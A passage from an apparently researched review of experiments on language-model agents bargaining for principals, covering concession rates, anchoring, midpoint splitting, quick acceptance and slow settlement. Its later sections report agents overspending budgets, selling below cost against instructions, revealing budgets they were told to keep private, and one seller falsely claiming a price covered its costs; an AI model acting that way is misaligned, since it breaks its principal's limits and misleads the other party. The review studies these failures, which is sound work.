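| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's proposers gave more chips and gained less. This combination suggests softness more strongly than either result alone, because a proposer can sensibly give several chips it doesn't value for one it does, and a small gain can come from trading only a few chips. Other GPT-4o agents usually accepted these offers, while people refused each other's offers more often. The Bayesian agents' offers were also often refused.

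Qian and colleagues link people's nearly one-for-one offers to norms of fairness. That may be right, although participants who described their strategy as seeking profit outnumbered those who described it as collaborating by two to one.

Despite these differences, the gap in total gains between GPT-4o groups and human groups was small enough to be due to chance in games with two, three or four colours. When all players are equally generous, a player who gives too much as a proposer gets it back when others propose. A GPT-4o agent grouped with two Bayesian agents would not get it back. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so they could not measure how much such an agent would lose.

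The Bayesian agents' success also shows that a group can trade well without generous offers. In the sealed-bid bargaining of Chatterjee and Samuelson, demanding bidders lost deals permanently. Here the Bayesian agents could ask for a lot because a refusal used up only one of nine turns, and they learned something from it about the other players' values.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people in every version of the game. In the two-colour version, its proposers lost an average of 31 cents on accepted offers, although the prompt prohibited proposing trades at a loss. These losses look more like poor arithmetic than generosity. A second version of each model drafted several offers and chose among them, but this changed the total gains very little.

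The game also produced a small-scale kind of premature agreement. Qian and colleagues replayed some games to see what a different decision would have brought. In one, a player accepted an offer on the first turn, raising the value of their chips to $10.80. A better offer came one turn later and would have brought the total to $11.00, but the player no longer had the chips to accept it. The language models made slightly more mistakes of this kind than the others did.

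Two smaller and newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, bargained cautiously in another way. About 90% of their offers swapped one chip for one chip, so even a good trade gained them almost nothing. Qian and colleagues also report that these models could not reliably propose valid trades, which suggests that they had trouble with the game itself.

### Business students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school negotiate the sale of a small apartment building to GPT-5. They had at most six rounds to agree on a price, and the surplus was $200,000. GPT-5 bargained unaided in some sessions and with scaffolding in others. The scaffolding was software that made it track what the student seemed to want and plan each round before writing.

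Without scaffolding, GPT-5 took an average of $116,279, or 58% of the total, and the students took $83,721. With scaffolding, GPT-5's share was 62%. Each share is based on 34 negotiations. Chance could explain the difference between GPT-5's two shares, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5's lead over the students.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models in general yield more than people do. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 bargains better than the students, because the students were always the sellers. Zhu and colleagues did not have students bargain with each other over the same building, so buyers may do well in this case whoever they are. The averages also exclude the 7 of 89 sessions that ended without a deal, in which neither side gained anything.

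In a second exercise, the students negotiated with GPT-5 over the terms of a senior marketing job, as either recruiter or candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, starting date and location. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 always had scaffolding.

The students took 53.8% of the surplus on average. The analysis covered only 40 negotiations, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 63%. The result therefore doesn't show that the students were better, or that the two sides were equally good.

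### Small models, sellers or language models in general?

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models bargain with one another. The table shows eight of them, all without scaffolding. The middle column gives the average share of the surplus that each model kept when haggling over the price of clearing storm debris, where it played homeowner and contractor equally often. The last column gives the total gain, as a percentage of the maximum, when each model negotiated a six-issue consulting job with a copy of itself. Pairs of students reached 87.4%.

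| Model | Share kept when haggling over price | Total gain with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.0% | 80.5% |
| o4-mini-high | 51.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7% | 82.2% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 36.0% | 81.4% |

Softness on price isn't confined to small or older models, since they aren't the ones at the bottom of the middle column. o4-mini-high, a version of one of the models that sold the house so cheaply, kept about half of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.5, which was newer and one of the strongest models in the study, kept less than 45%.

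Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first when the models negotiated with each other over several issues without scaffolding, though the leading models were too close to rank with confidence. An agent can apparently concede on price and still do well when there is more to trade.

Conceding more didn't lead to more agreements. In the negotiations over storm debris, ERNIE 4.5 kept the smallest share and closed the fewest deals, 77%, while GPT-5 kept the largest share and closed 99%. Another model rated every negotiator as a partner for repeat business, and GPT-5's rating was among the highest across all the negotiations between models. Better-rated models tended to keep slightly less. A lead of 0.05 on the rating's scale from 0 to 1 went with a loss of about one percentage point of the surplus.

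The 13 models are not a typical sample. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 and dropped any that made a deal in a test where no acceptable deal existed. Of the 232 models that worked reliably enough to take this test, only 149 walked away in all six attempts. The selection may have removed some of the softest negotiators, and a firm that picks a model without such a test could end up with one.

Role may matter as much as the choice of model. In the main house sale, GPT-4.1-mini took everything as the buyer and gave everything away as the seller. GPT-5 beat the students only as a buyer. In the marketing job negotiation, students averaged 33,675 points as recruiters and 23,100 as candidates. That gap is wider than the gap between the students' overall average of 28,388 and GPT-5's 22,682, but with 20 students in each role, it could be due to chance.

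None of these experiments measured whether models concede earlier than people. Shah and colleagues' two measures do not include the turn on which a concession comes, the chip game consisted of separate offers, and Zhu and colleagues compared final terms. Their results give no reason to treat softness as a general trait of language models. Softness is clearest in sellers running on small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, but for GPT-4.1-mini a different prompt was enough to make the buyer the soft side.

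## Do first offers and midpoints decide where agents settle?

When people negotiate, the first offer strongly affects the final terms, and the side that makes it usually gets the better deal. Researchers found part of this pattern in a camera sale run with three Gemini models. All three buyers paid more on average when the seller asked for more, but only two paid less when they made the first offer. The higher asking price may have anchored the buyers by raising their estimate of the camera's value. But an agent that always splits the difference would also pay more, even if its estimate stayed the same, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

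### First offers between people

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments in which either the buyer or the seller made the first offer. Whichever side went first got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator thought about the opener's alternatives or reservation value.

Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled 19 effects from negotiation experiments and found that early numbers strongly influenced outcomes. They expected a weaker influence on negotiators who knew a lot about the item's value or had bargaining experience, but found only partial support for either idea.

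*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger analysis, covering 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The table gives its main results as the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. A positive number favors the side that made the offer.

| Comparison | Effects pooled | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Terms when opening rather than replying | 80 | +0.42 |
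| Terms after an ambitious rather than a moderate first offer | 187 | +1.14 |
| Chance of a deal after an ambitious first offer | 13 | −0.42 |
| Counterpart's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | 41 | −0.40 |

The gains in the first two rows count only negotiations that ended in a deal, so they exclude sellers who asked for far too much and lost the buyer.

Opening first doesn't help everywhere, either. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that the true effect ranges from −0.32 to +1.16 across the middle 80% of settings. One reason is that an opener who knows little about the counterpart can ask for less than the counterpart would have paid. *When your anchor sinks your boat* tested negotiations in which one side had full background information and the other had none, and concluded that each side did better when the other opened.

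The correlation between first offers and final terms averaged 0.62 over 53 effects. Squared, that means first offers accounted for about 38% of the variation in final terms. The effects were smaller in negotiations over several issues, although the agents that Cosentino and colleagues studied followed opening offers in such negotiations too.

### How splitting the difference rewards an extreme opening

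In the folding bike example, the invented reservation values are $40 for the seller and $90 for the buyer. With an asking price of $75 and a counteroffer of $55, the midpoint is $65 and each side gains $25. If the buyer's agent had offered $35 instead, the midpoint would have been $55, giving the buyer $35 and the seller $15. The buyer's agent could offer as little as $5 before the midpoint fell below the seller's minimum. The seller's agent can respond by opening higher, since $95 and $35 bring the midpoint back to $65, but two extreme openings make it more likely that one side leaves.

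Agents do not always accept the midpoint of their first offers. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) includes a bicycle sale in which the seller's agent asks $450 and the buyer's agent offers $350. The seller's agent proposes to "meet in the middle" at $400. The buyer's agent then offers $375, halfway between its first offer and the proposed $400. The seller's agent accepts, having come down by $75 while the buyer's agent went up by $25.

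Suppose two agents continued like this, each in turn offering the midpoint of the two latest offers. The one that moves first gives up half of the original gap, then an eighth, then a thirty-second, and so on:

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

The other gives up the remaining third. For the folding bike, with an asking price of $75, the possible prices are:

| Buyer's first offer | Midpoint accepted at once | Seller is first to halve the gap | Buyer is first to halve the gap |
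|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | $65.00 | $61.67 | $68.33 |
| $35 | $55.00 | $48.33 | $61.67 |

The buyer's agent saves its principal between $6.67 and $13.33 by opening $20 lower, even though nothing about the bike or the two principals has changed. A seller's agent gets a lower price if it opens moderately, and a lower one still if it is also the first to suggest the midpoint.

The published transcripts contain several such suggestions. Besides the $400 offer, one seller's agent proposed $375 between $400 and $350, and another proposed $515 between $550 and $480. All three are exact midpoints. The buyer's limit in the last case was $500, so the agent that proposed $515 seems to have computed the midpoint without much regard for whether the buyer could accept it. The researchers chose these transcripts to illustrate other points, so we can't infer from them how often agents behave this way.

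### Raising the asking price

In the camera sale, Oh and colleagues gave the seller a cost of $400 and the buyer a limit of $500, which left a surplus of $100. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, both above the buyer's limit so that every sale would require some bargaining. In a third, the buyer named the first price. The table shows the average final prices for three buyers, all running on Gemini models that Google has since replaced.

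| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller asked for $30 more, the three buyers paid an average of $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40 more, or 42, 49 and 18 cents for each extra dollar asked. For each pairing of models, Oh and colleagues ran only ten negotiations, and they give no margin of error, so the smallest difference could easily be due to chance.

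Two habits could produce these figures. The buyers may have made higher counteroffers after seeing a higher asking price, which is what psychologists usually mean by anchoring. Or they may have made the same counteroffer in both versions and then met the seller partway. In that case, each extra dollar in the asking price would raise the final price by 50 cents if the agents accepted the midpoint at once, or by 33 cents if they kept halving the gap, with the seller going first. The counteroffers would help distinguish these explanations, but the reported results are final prices.

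In an appendix, Oh and colleagues make the much stronger claim that early anchors explain most of the variation in final prices, which would be more than the 38% found among people. They give no calculation to support this claim, and it does not appear in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, a 2026 follow-up by largely the same team. The follow-up repeats the camera results, so it is not an independent replication.

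Even a correct calculation might be weak evidence about anchoring. The agents bargained over nine kinds of product, from a cup with an asking price of $35 to a smartphone at $850. If the researchers pooled all these sales, first offers would predict final prices almost perfectly, simply because phones cost more than cups.

Oh and colleagues also found that agents from the same model family usually agreed more often than agents from different families, with GPT-4o-mini as an exception. Their agreement rates don't show whether the agents moved toward the midpoint, the first offer or something else.

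### When the buyer's first offer hurts the buyer

Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more when it made the first offer than when the seller did. The difference may be noise, but a buyer's agent can harm its principal by opening too high.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* includes an example in which a GPT-4o-mini buyer and a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller negotiate over a camera. The seller asked for $550. The buyer offered $480, only $20 below its limit, although the seller would have profited at any price above $400. The buyer then lowered its offer to $475 and $450, while the seller came down to $500. The seller refused $450 because it wrongly treated that price as below cost. The buyer went back to $480, and the seller accepted.

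The researchers blame the price on the reversals, which they say weakened the buyer's anchor by making its willingness to pay look inconsistent. But the opening offer of $480 probably hurt the buyer more, because it gave the seller's agent little reason to take less. The buyer ended up with $20 of a $100 surplus. In another bicycle sale, a GPT-4o-mini buyer lowered its offer from $350 to $340 after the seller's agent had lowered its price, and still got a deal. Oh and colleagues suspect that moves like this would stall talks with a human seller.

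Buyers can also open much lower. The follow-up tested a script that sets the buyer's offers in advance, rising evenly from half of the buyer's limit to the full limit. The language model puts these offers into words. The table compares this script with two versions in which the model chose its own offers, one with a formula for scoring possible deals and one without. The buyers ran on models from late 2025 and faced a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller. Each cell gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal and the buyer's average gain per negotiation, counting negotiations without a deal as zero.

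| Buyer | Own offers | Scripted offers | Own offers with scoring formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6%, $22.50 | 50.4%, $25.10 | 99.1%, $30.70 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 100%, $14.40 | 12.2%, $6.30 | 99.8%, $24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8%, $6.10 | 67.1%, $40.60 | 99.8%, $19.60 |

The buyers' limits averaged about $301, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid an average of $295 when it chose its own offers. If the sellers' costs were the same as in the original study, the average surplus was about $77, of which Claude kept 8% and GPT-5.1 29%. With the script, Claude lost a third of the deals but gained more than six times as much per negotiation.

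The same script worked badly for DeepSeek, which reached a deal only about one time in eight. As with people, an ambitious opening can therefore lose the deal, and whether it helps overall depends on how many deals are lost. The models presumably differed in how they worded the offers or when they gave up. The script also controlled how fast the offers rose, so the opening alone may not explain Claude's gain.

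### When following the first offer makes sense

An asking price can contain useful information. Orr and Guthrie point out that a buyer can usually learn something about a house's market value from its list price. But buyers can go wrong if they rely on the price too heavily, or if they are influenced by a number that has nothing to do with the item.

In the best-known demonstration of the second problem, Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the 10 guessed 25%, while those who saw the 65 guessed 45%. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effects from experiments in which participants compared a supposedly arbitrary number with the thing they were judging. Although following such a number is plainly a mistake, the average effect was 0.825 standard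 deviations, and it remained large after corrections for unpublished results.

Following a seller's asking price may be reasonable. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game, an asking price that is $10 higher means the seller's reservation value is $15 higher, so a buyer who saw the price would be right to raise its estimate of that value by $15. In ordinary haggling, the seller knows the buyer will see the asking price and respond to it, so the seller has another reason to inflate it and the buyer should trust it less.

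In the camera sale, the researchers changed the asking price but kept the seller's cost at $400, so the higher price contained no information about the cost. The buyers couldn't have known that, so although they paid more than they needed to, this doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. The researchers could test for error better by telling the buyer's agent that the asking price was drawn at random.

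Research on people has the same problem. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment by Bottom and Paese in which MBA students negotiated the sale of a used truck. Buyers received a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from somebody else, and paid an average of $18,110, $18,742 or $19,733 respectively. Each extra dollar in the tip raised the price by about 32 cents. Orr and Guthrie treat this as anchoring, but the tip was about the seller's outside option, which a sensible buyer would take into account.

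A study by Korobkin and Guthrie comes closer to testing whether opening offers lead people into error. Students imagined a dispute over a defective car and received a final settlement offer of $12,000. They were more likely to accept it if the defendant had opened at $2,000 than at $10,000. The final offer was worth the same in both cases, so the opening should not have mattered to someone who cared only about the money.

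The scoring formula that Oh and colleagues gave to their agents builds in a similar effect. It rewards the buyer's share of the surplus and how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. It also rewards the discount:

discount score = (asking price − final price) / (asking price − seller's cost)

If the buyer pays $450 for the camera, the discount score is 0.67 when the asking price was $550 and 0.58 when it was $520, even though the buyer gets the same camera at the same price. Oh and colleagues chose the weights to match people's judgments of which of two negotiations had gone better for the buyer, and the full formula predicted those judgments better than profit alone did. People may enjoy a discount for its own sake, but a firm that only wants to spend less should leave the discount score out of the formula.

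### Thinking about the seller's costs

All three buyers in the later test still gained more with the formula than without it. A likely reason is that the formula includes the seller's cost, which the buyer's agent has to estimate. Similarly, in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, thinking about the other side's reservation value removed the advantage of making the first offer.

Oh and colleagues looked for this in the private reasoning that a GPT-4o buyer wrote over ten negotiations. With the formula, 21 of its 82 sentences concerned the seller's costs, profits or likely moves, compared with 1 of 48 without it. They also tried asking the agent to consider the seller's minimum price and flexibility, without giving it a formula. This raised GPT-4o's average score for single products from 1.12 to 1.64, about as much as the formula did.

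These experiments did not vary the asking price, so they can't show whether the prompts made the agents less sensitive to it or just tougher. An estimate of the seller's cost can itself depend on the seller's offers. In one negotiation, the buyer's agent first assumed a cost of $300, then raised its estimate to $350 after the seller lowered its price by $50.

### Are agents more anchored than people?

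The 38% from human studies can't be compared directly with the 18 to 49 cents from the agents' camera sale, because the human figure comes from a correlation, which depends on how much first offers vary as well as on how strongly people respond to them. If every extra dollar in the asking price adds 50 cents to the final price, the correlation will be high when asking prices range from $300 to $900 and much lower when they range from $520 to $550.

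The truck experiment allows a rough comparison in cents, and its 32 cents falls in the middle of the agents' range. But the students had a tip about the seller's alternatives, while the agents had only an asking price. Shah and colleagues' house sale can't answer the question either, because its asking price never changed.

A fair test would give people and agents the same item, the same reservation values and a randomly chosen asking price. It would record the first counteroffer, the final price and the number of talks that fail. Testing for midpoints needs care because negotiators also like round numbers. An offer of $400 between $450 and $350 could come from splitting the difference or from a preference for round numbers. If the latest offers were $447 and $352, an agent that proposed $399.50 would almost certainly be splitting the difference.

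## Do agents close deals too fast, or deals they should refuse?

Some agents settle too quickly, and others haggle longer than their instructions justify. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, buyers' agents accepted the first proposal they received at least 60% of the time. Agents negotiating supply contracts took more than twice as many rounds as rational negotiators would need. Weaker models also accepted deals that left their principals worse off than no deal would have, sometimes by going over a stated spending limit.

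### Taking the first proposal

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for invented customers dealt with agents for invented restaurants and building contractors. One customer wanted a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent was told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It searched a list of businesses, messaged some of them to ask about prices and amenities, received proposals that named the items and the price, and bought by paying for one of them.

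The customer's gain is

gain = value of the order − price paid

A purchase is worth twice the average price of the requested items if it meets every requirement, and zero otherwise. This formula has no penalty for delay, so an agent that already has one proposal loses nothing by waiting for more.

Most agents bought without waiting, paying for the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever for the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. It therefore chose the first 4.5 times as often as the third, well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues claim for fast responders in general.

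The order of the search results mattered much less than the order in which proposals arrived. With three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position on the list about equally often. A likely reason is that an agent sees the whole list at once, while proposals arrive one by one. To compare proposals, the agent has to decide, when the first arrives, to wait for others it hasn't seen.

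Taking the first proposal costs the customer money only if a later one would have been better. In the earlier example with three sellers, a buyer who stopped at the first lost a third of what a full search would have brought. But if the businesses in the proposal test were identical, stopping at the first was a sensible way to save effort.

Other results from the same marketplace are mixed on how much harm quick acceptance does. When the search returned only the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the largest total gain possible. They also did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. Agents that ignored price and took whatever came first would probably not have done this well, unless the search had already removed the expensive businesses.

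Customers gained less when their agents saw longer lists of search results. In the market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100. The customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and contacting more did not bring better results. The researchers suspect that agents with long lists write to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early proposal from one of them. That would be premature agreement, but the longer lists might simply have confused the agents.

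### Estimating the next offer

The simulated counterparts in Zhang and colleagues' test follow fixed rules, so the researchers can work out what each would have offered next. Each has a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Some use language that reflects their stance and others reveal little, so an agent that relies on tone will do worse against the second kind.

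Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro kept much less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6, although both closed nearly every possible deal. An agent might settle for too little because it misjudges the counterpart, or because it judges the counterpart correctly and accepts a poor offer anyway. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues run the same negotiations with three levels of information. The agent gets either no extra information, the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, or the traits themselves.

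In an invented example, an agent earns an average of $20 on its own, $24 when given the correct probabilities and $26 when it knows the counterpart's traits, while the best possible strategy earns $40. The agent loses $4 by misreading the counterpart and $2 because some uncertainty remains. It loses the other $14 by bargaining badly even when it knows the traits, so better guesses about the counterpart would not recover that money. The method is imperfect, because extra information in a prompt can also make a model do worse.

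The benchmark also includes negotiations with no bargaining zone, and Zhang and colleagues count any agreements in those separately.

### Deals that break the principal's limits

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such limits with 50 real products, drawn from a set of cars, electronic devices and houses. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller's agent was told the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could. It made the first offer, and the talks could last up to 30 rounds.

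Each of nine models bargained with every other model and with itself at five budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 20% below the wholesale cost. At the smallest budget, no price satisfies both sides' instructions, so in every sale at least one side breaks its instructions.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
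|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

These averages understate how often agents fail when the buyer's budget is low. No buyer overspent with a budget at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three smaller budgets. If the five budgets count equally, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in almost 20% of negotiations with those smaller budgets, and GPT-3.5 in just over 10%. That may be why the paper's text gives GPT-3.5's overspending rate as above 10% while its table lists 6.25%. Sellers were also most likely to sell at a loss when the buyer's budget was below cost, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those negotiations.

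Strong bargainers don't always stay within their limits. o3 was the strongest bargainer overall in this study, but it overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini did far worse in the supply-contract experiment. Liang and Xu told their agents never to accept a loss, but 36.2% of the contracts between two GPT-4o-mini agents lost money for one side, usually the buyer. The figure was 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7% for Qwen3-32B. The other five models had no loss-making contracts.

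The difference probably comes from the arithmetic. A buyer with a budget only has to compare two numbers. In the supply contracts, the buyer resold each unit for $60 and had to estimate how many it would sell. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and expected a small profit. But selling all 40 would only bring in $2,400, and the expected revenue was about $2,161. In another negotiation, a seller asked $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make, and assured the buyer that the price covered its costs.

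GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only two models that did not reason privately at length before answering. They were also among the oldest, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of reasoning or their age made them unreliable.

A profitable contract was always possible in Liang and Xu's experiment, so most of what one side lost on a bad contract went to the other. The loss-making contracts reduced the total surplus by only about half a percentage point. They would therefore barely show up in a study that measured only total surplus, even though a principal would want an agent to refuse them. A simple program could catch them by calculating each side's expected profit before signing.

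### Paying more because the budget is larger

Buyers' agents also did worse when they had more to spend. Across all nine models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the average discount from the retail price shrank as the budget grew, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the best and the worst. They conclude that agents with a generous budget accept a price once it is below that budget, instead of pushing for a lower one.

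Some of this gap would appear even if every agent bargained equally hard. Suppose an item retails for $100 and costs $80 wholesale. A buyer with a budget of $90 can buy only at a discount of 10% or more, while a buyer with $120 can also buy at full price. The smaller budget rules out deals with small discounts, so the average discount on the remaining deals is higher.

The purchases above the retail price are clearer evidence of a mistake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it, although both sides knew the retail price from the start. The other five models did not. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked about the budget early, and the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to. The seller then moved its price toward the budget, and the buyer agreed.

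The buyer of the folding bike in Project Deal took a similar risk when it announced its spending limit. An agent that treats a spending limit as a reservation value will accept prices its principal would refuse.

### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a principal loses by using a weaker model than the counterpart's. They used two DeepSeek-R1 agents as the baseline, then replaced either the buyer or the seller with a weaker model. The table covers 39 cases in which all seven pairings made a deal.

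| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

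A weak seller cost its principal much more than a weak buyer did. One reason is that the two DeepSeek-R1 agents already settled only 6% below the retail price. A weak buyer could lose only that discount before paying full price, while a weak seller could drop to its cost or below. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses heavily influence the last column.

A discount cuts the seller's profit by a larger percentage than it cuts the price, so the researchers understate the loss when they describe the fall in price as a fall in the seller's earnings. On a $100 item with the invented wholesale cost of $80, a DeepSeek-R1 seller that gives a 6.11% discount makes a profit of $13.89. A GPT-3.5 seller that gives 17.35% makes $2.65, or 81% less. Across all their negotiations as sellers, DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much.

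### Bargaining for too long

Liang and Xu's agents had the opposite problem. Their buyer knows whether to expect demand of around 80 units or around 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make. After allowing for unsold stock, the best order when demand is high is 80 units, with an expected surplus of about $2,161, and the best order when demand is low is 40 units, with an expected surplus of about $961. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for at most ten rounds.

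The rational benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs after every offer. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts in the first round. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. The average is therefore 1 round when the buyer opens and 1.5 when the seller does, or 1.25 overall.

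As in Rubinstein's model, each round of delay reduced a side's profit to a fraction of its previous value. The fraction was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and both agents knew both sides' fractions. At 0.4, a deal in round three was worth 16% of the same deal in round one, compared with 81% at 0.9.

In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. With the few failed talks counted as zero, the agents realised 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before the cost of delay and 66.2% after it. The rational players realised 96.4% after delay. The table breaks these figures down by patience.

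| Buyer's d | Seller's d | Agents' rounds | Agents' surplus before delay | Agents' surplus after delay | Rational surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% | 96.7% |

These agents settled later than their instructions warranted. They settled sooner when delay cost them more, but not nearly soon enough. Buyers that lost 60% of their profit with each round were still haggling in the third.

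Outside the experiment, a round between two agents takes seconds. A firm that needs its goods next month loses almost nothing if its agent takes three rounds instead of one, so the 95.4% is the more relevant number for most firms. For this reason, Liang and Xu describe the figures after delay as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms would lose.

Longer talks did not create more value. When Liang and Xu removed every mention of patience from the prompts, the talks grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no detectable change in the total surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max both realised 98.7% of the surplus before the cost of delay, but Gemini took 2.45 rounds and Qwen3-Max took 3.75. After that cost, Gemini kept 79.3% of the surplus and Qwen3-Max only 50.8%.

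But a principal cares about its own share as well as the total, and an agent can increase its share by holding out. Liang and Xu tested this by pairing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The profits below are before subtracting the cost of delay.

| Buyer | Seller | Rounds | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | $926 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 2.03 | $680 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 2.46 | $931 |
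| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | $777 |

Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, the GPT-5-mini seller settled two-thirds of a round sooner than the GPT-5.2 seller and earned $246 less. Waiting for the extra profit is worthwhile for a seller that loses 10% per round, but one that loses 60% per round would do better with the quicker deal. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's success to its willingness to hold out. Against a GPT-5-mini buyer, however, the two sellers took almost the same number of rounds and GPT-5.2 still earned $154 more, so it must have done something else better there, such as making better offers.

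In the consumer sales, some buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues saw this most often with Qwen2.5-7B as a buyer on a low budget. If the budget is below the seller's cost, the extra rounds waste only time and computing power, which is better than overspending. If a bargaining zone exists, the principal also loses the deal.

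### Slow but still soft

Opening offers were also correlated with final terms in these supply contracts. The table gives the correlation for all buyers together and then separately by demand.

| Who opens, and on what | All buyers | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Buyer, payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Seller, quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
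| Seller, payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

The 0.911 correlation arises mostly because buyers with high demand both ask for and receive more units. Within each level of demand, payments followed the opening offer about as closely as in negotiations between people, where the average correlation is 0.62. This correlation alone doesn't prove anchoring either.

Making the first offer brought little benefit. Buyers received 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did.

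The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than rational players would. When delay cost the buyer 60% per round and the seller only 10%, the benchmark gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the buyers got 40%. With the positions reversed, the benchmark gives the buyer about 91%, and the buyers got 71%. In both cases, the patient side bargained for three rounds and accepted much less than a rational player would have got in one or two. It may have bargained softly, or the impatient side may have refused to give in when it should have.

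## Do agents miss gains that would have served both principals?

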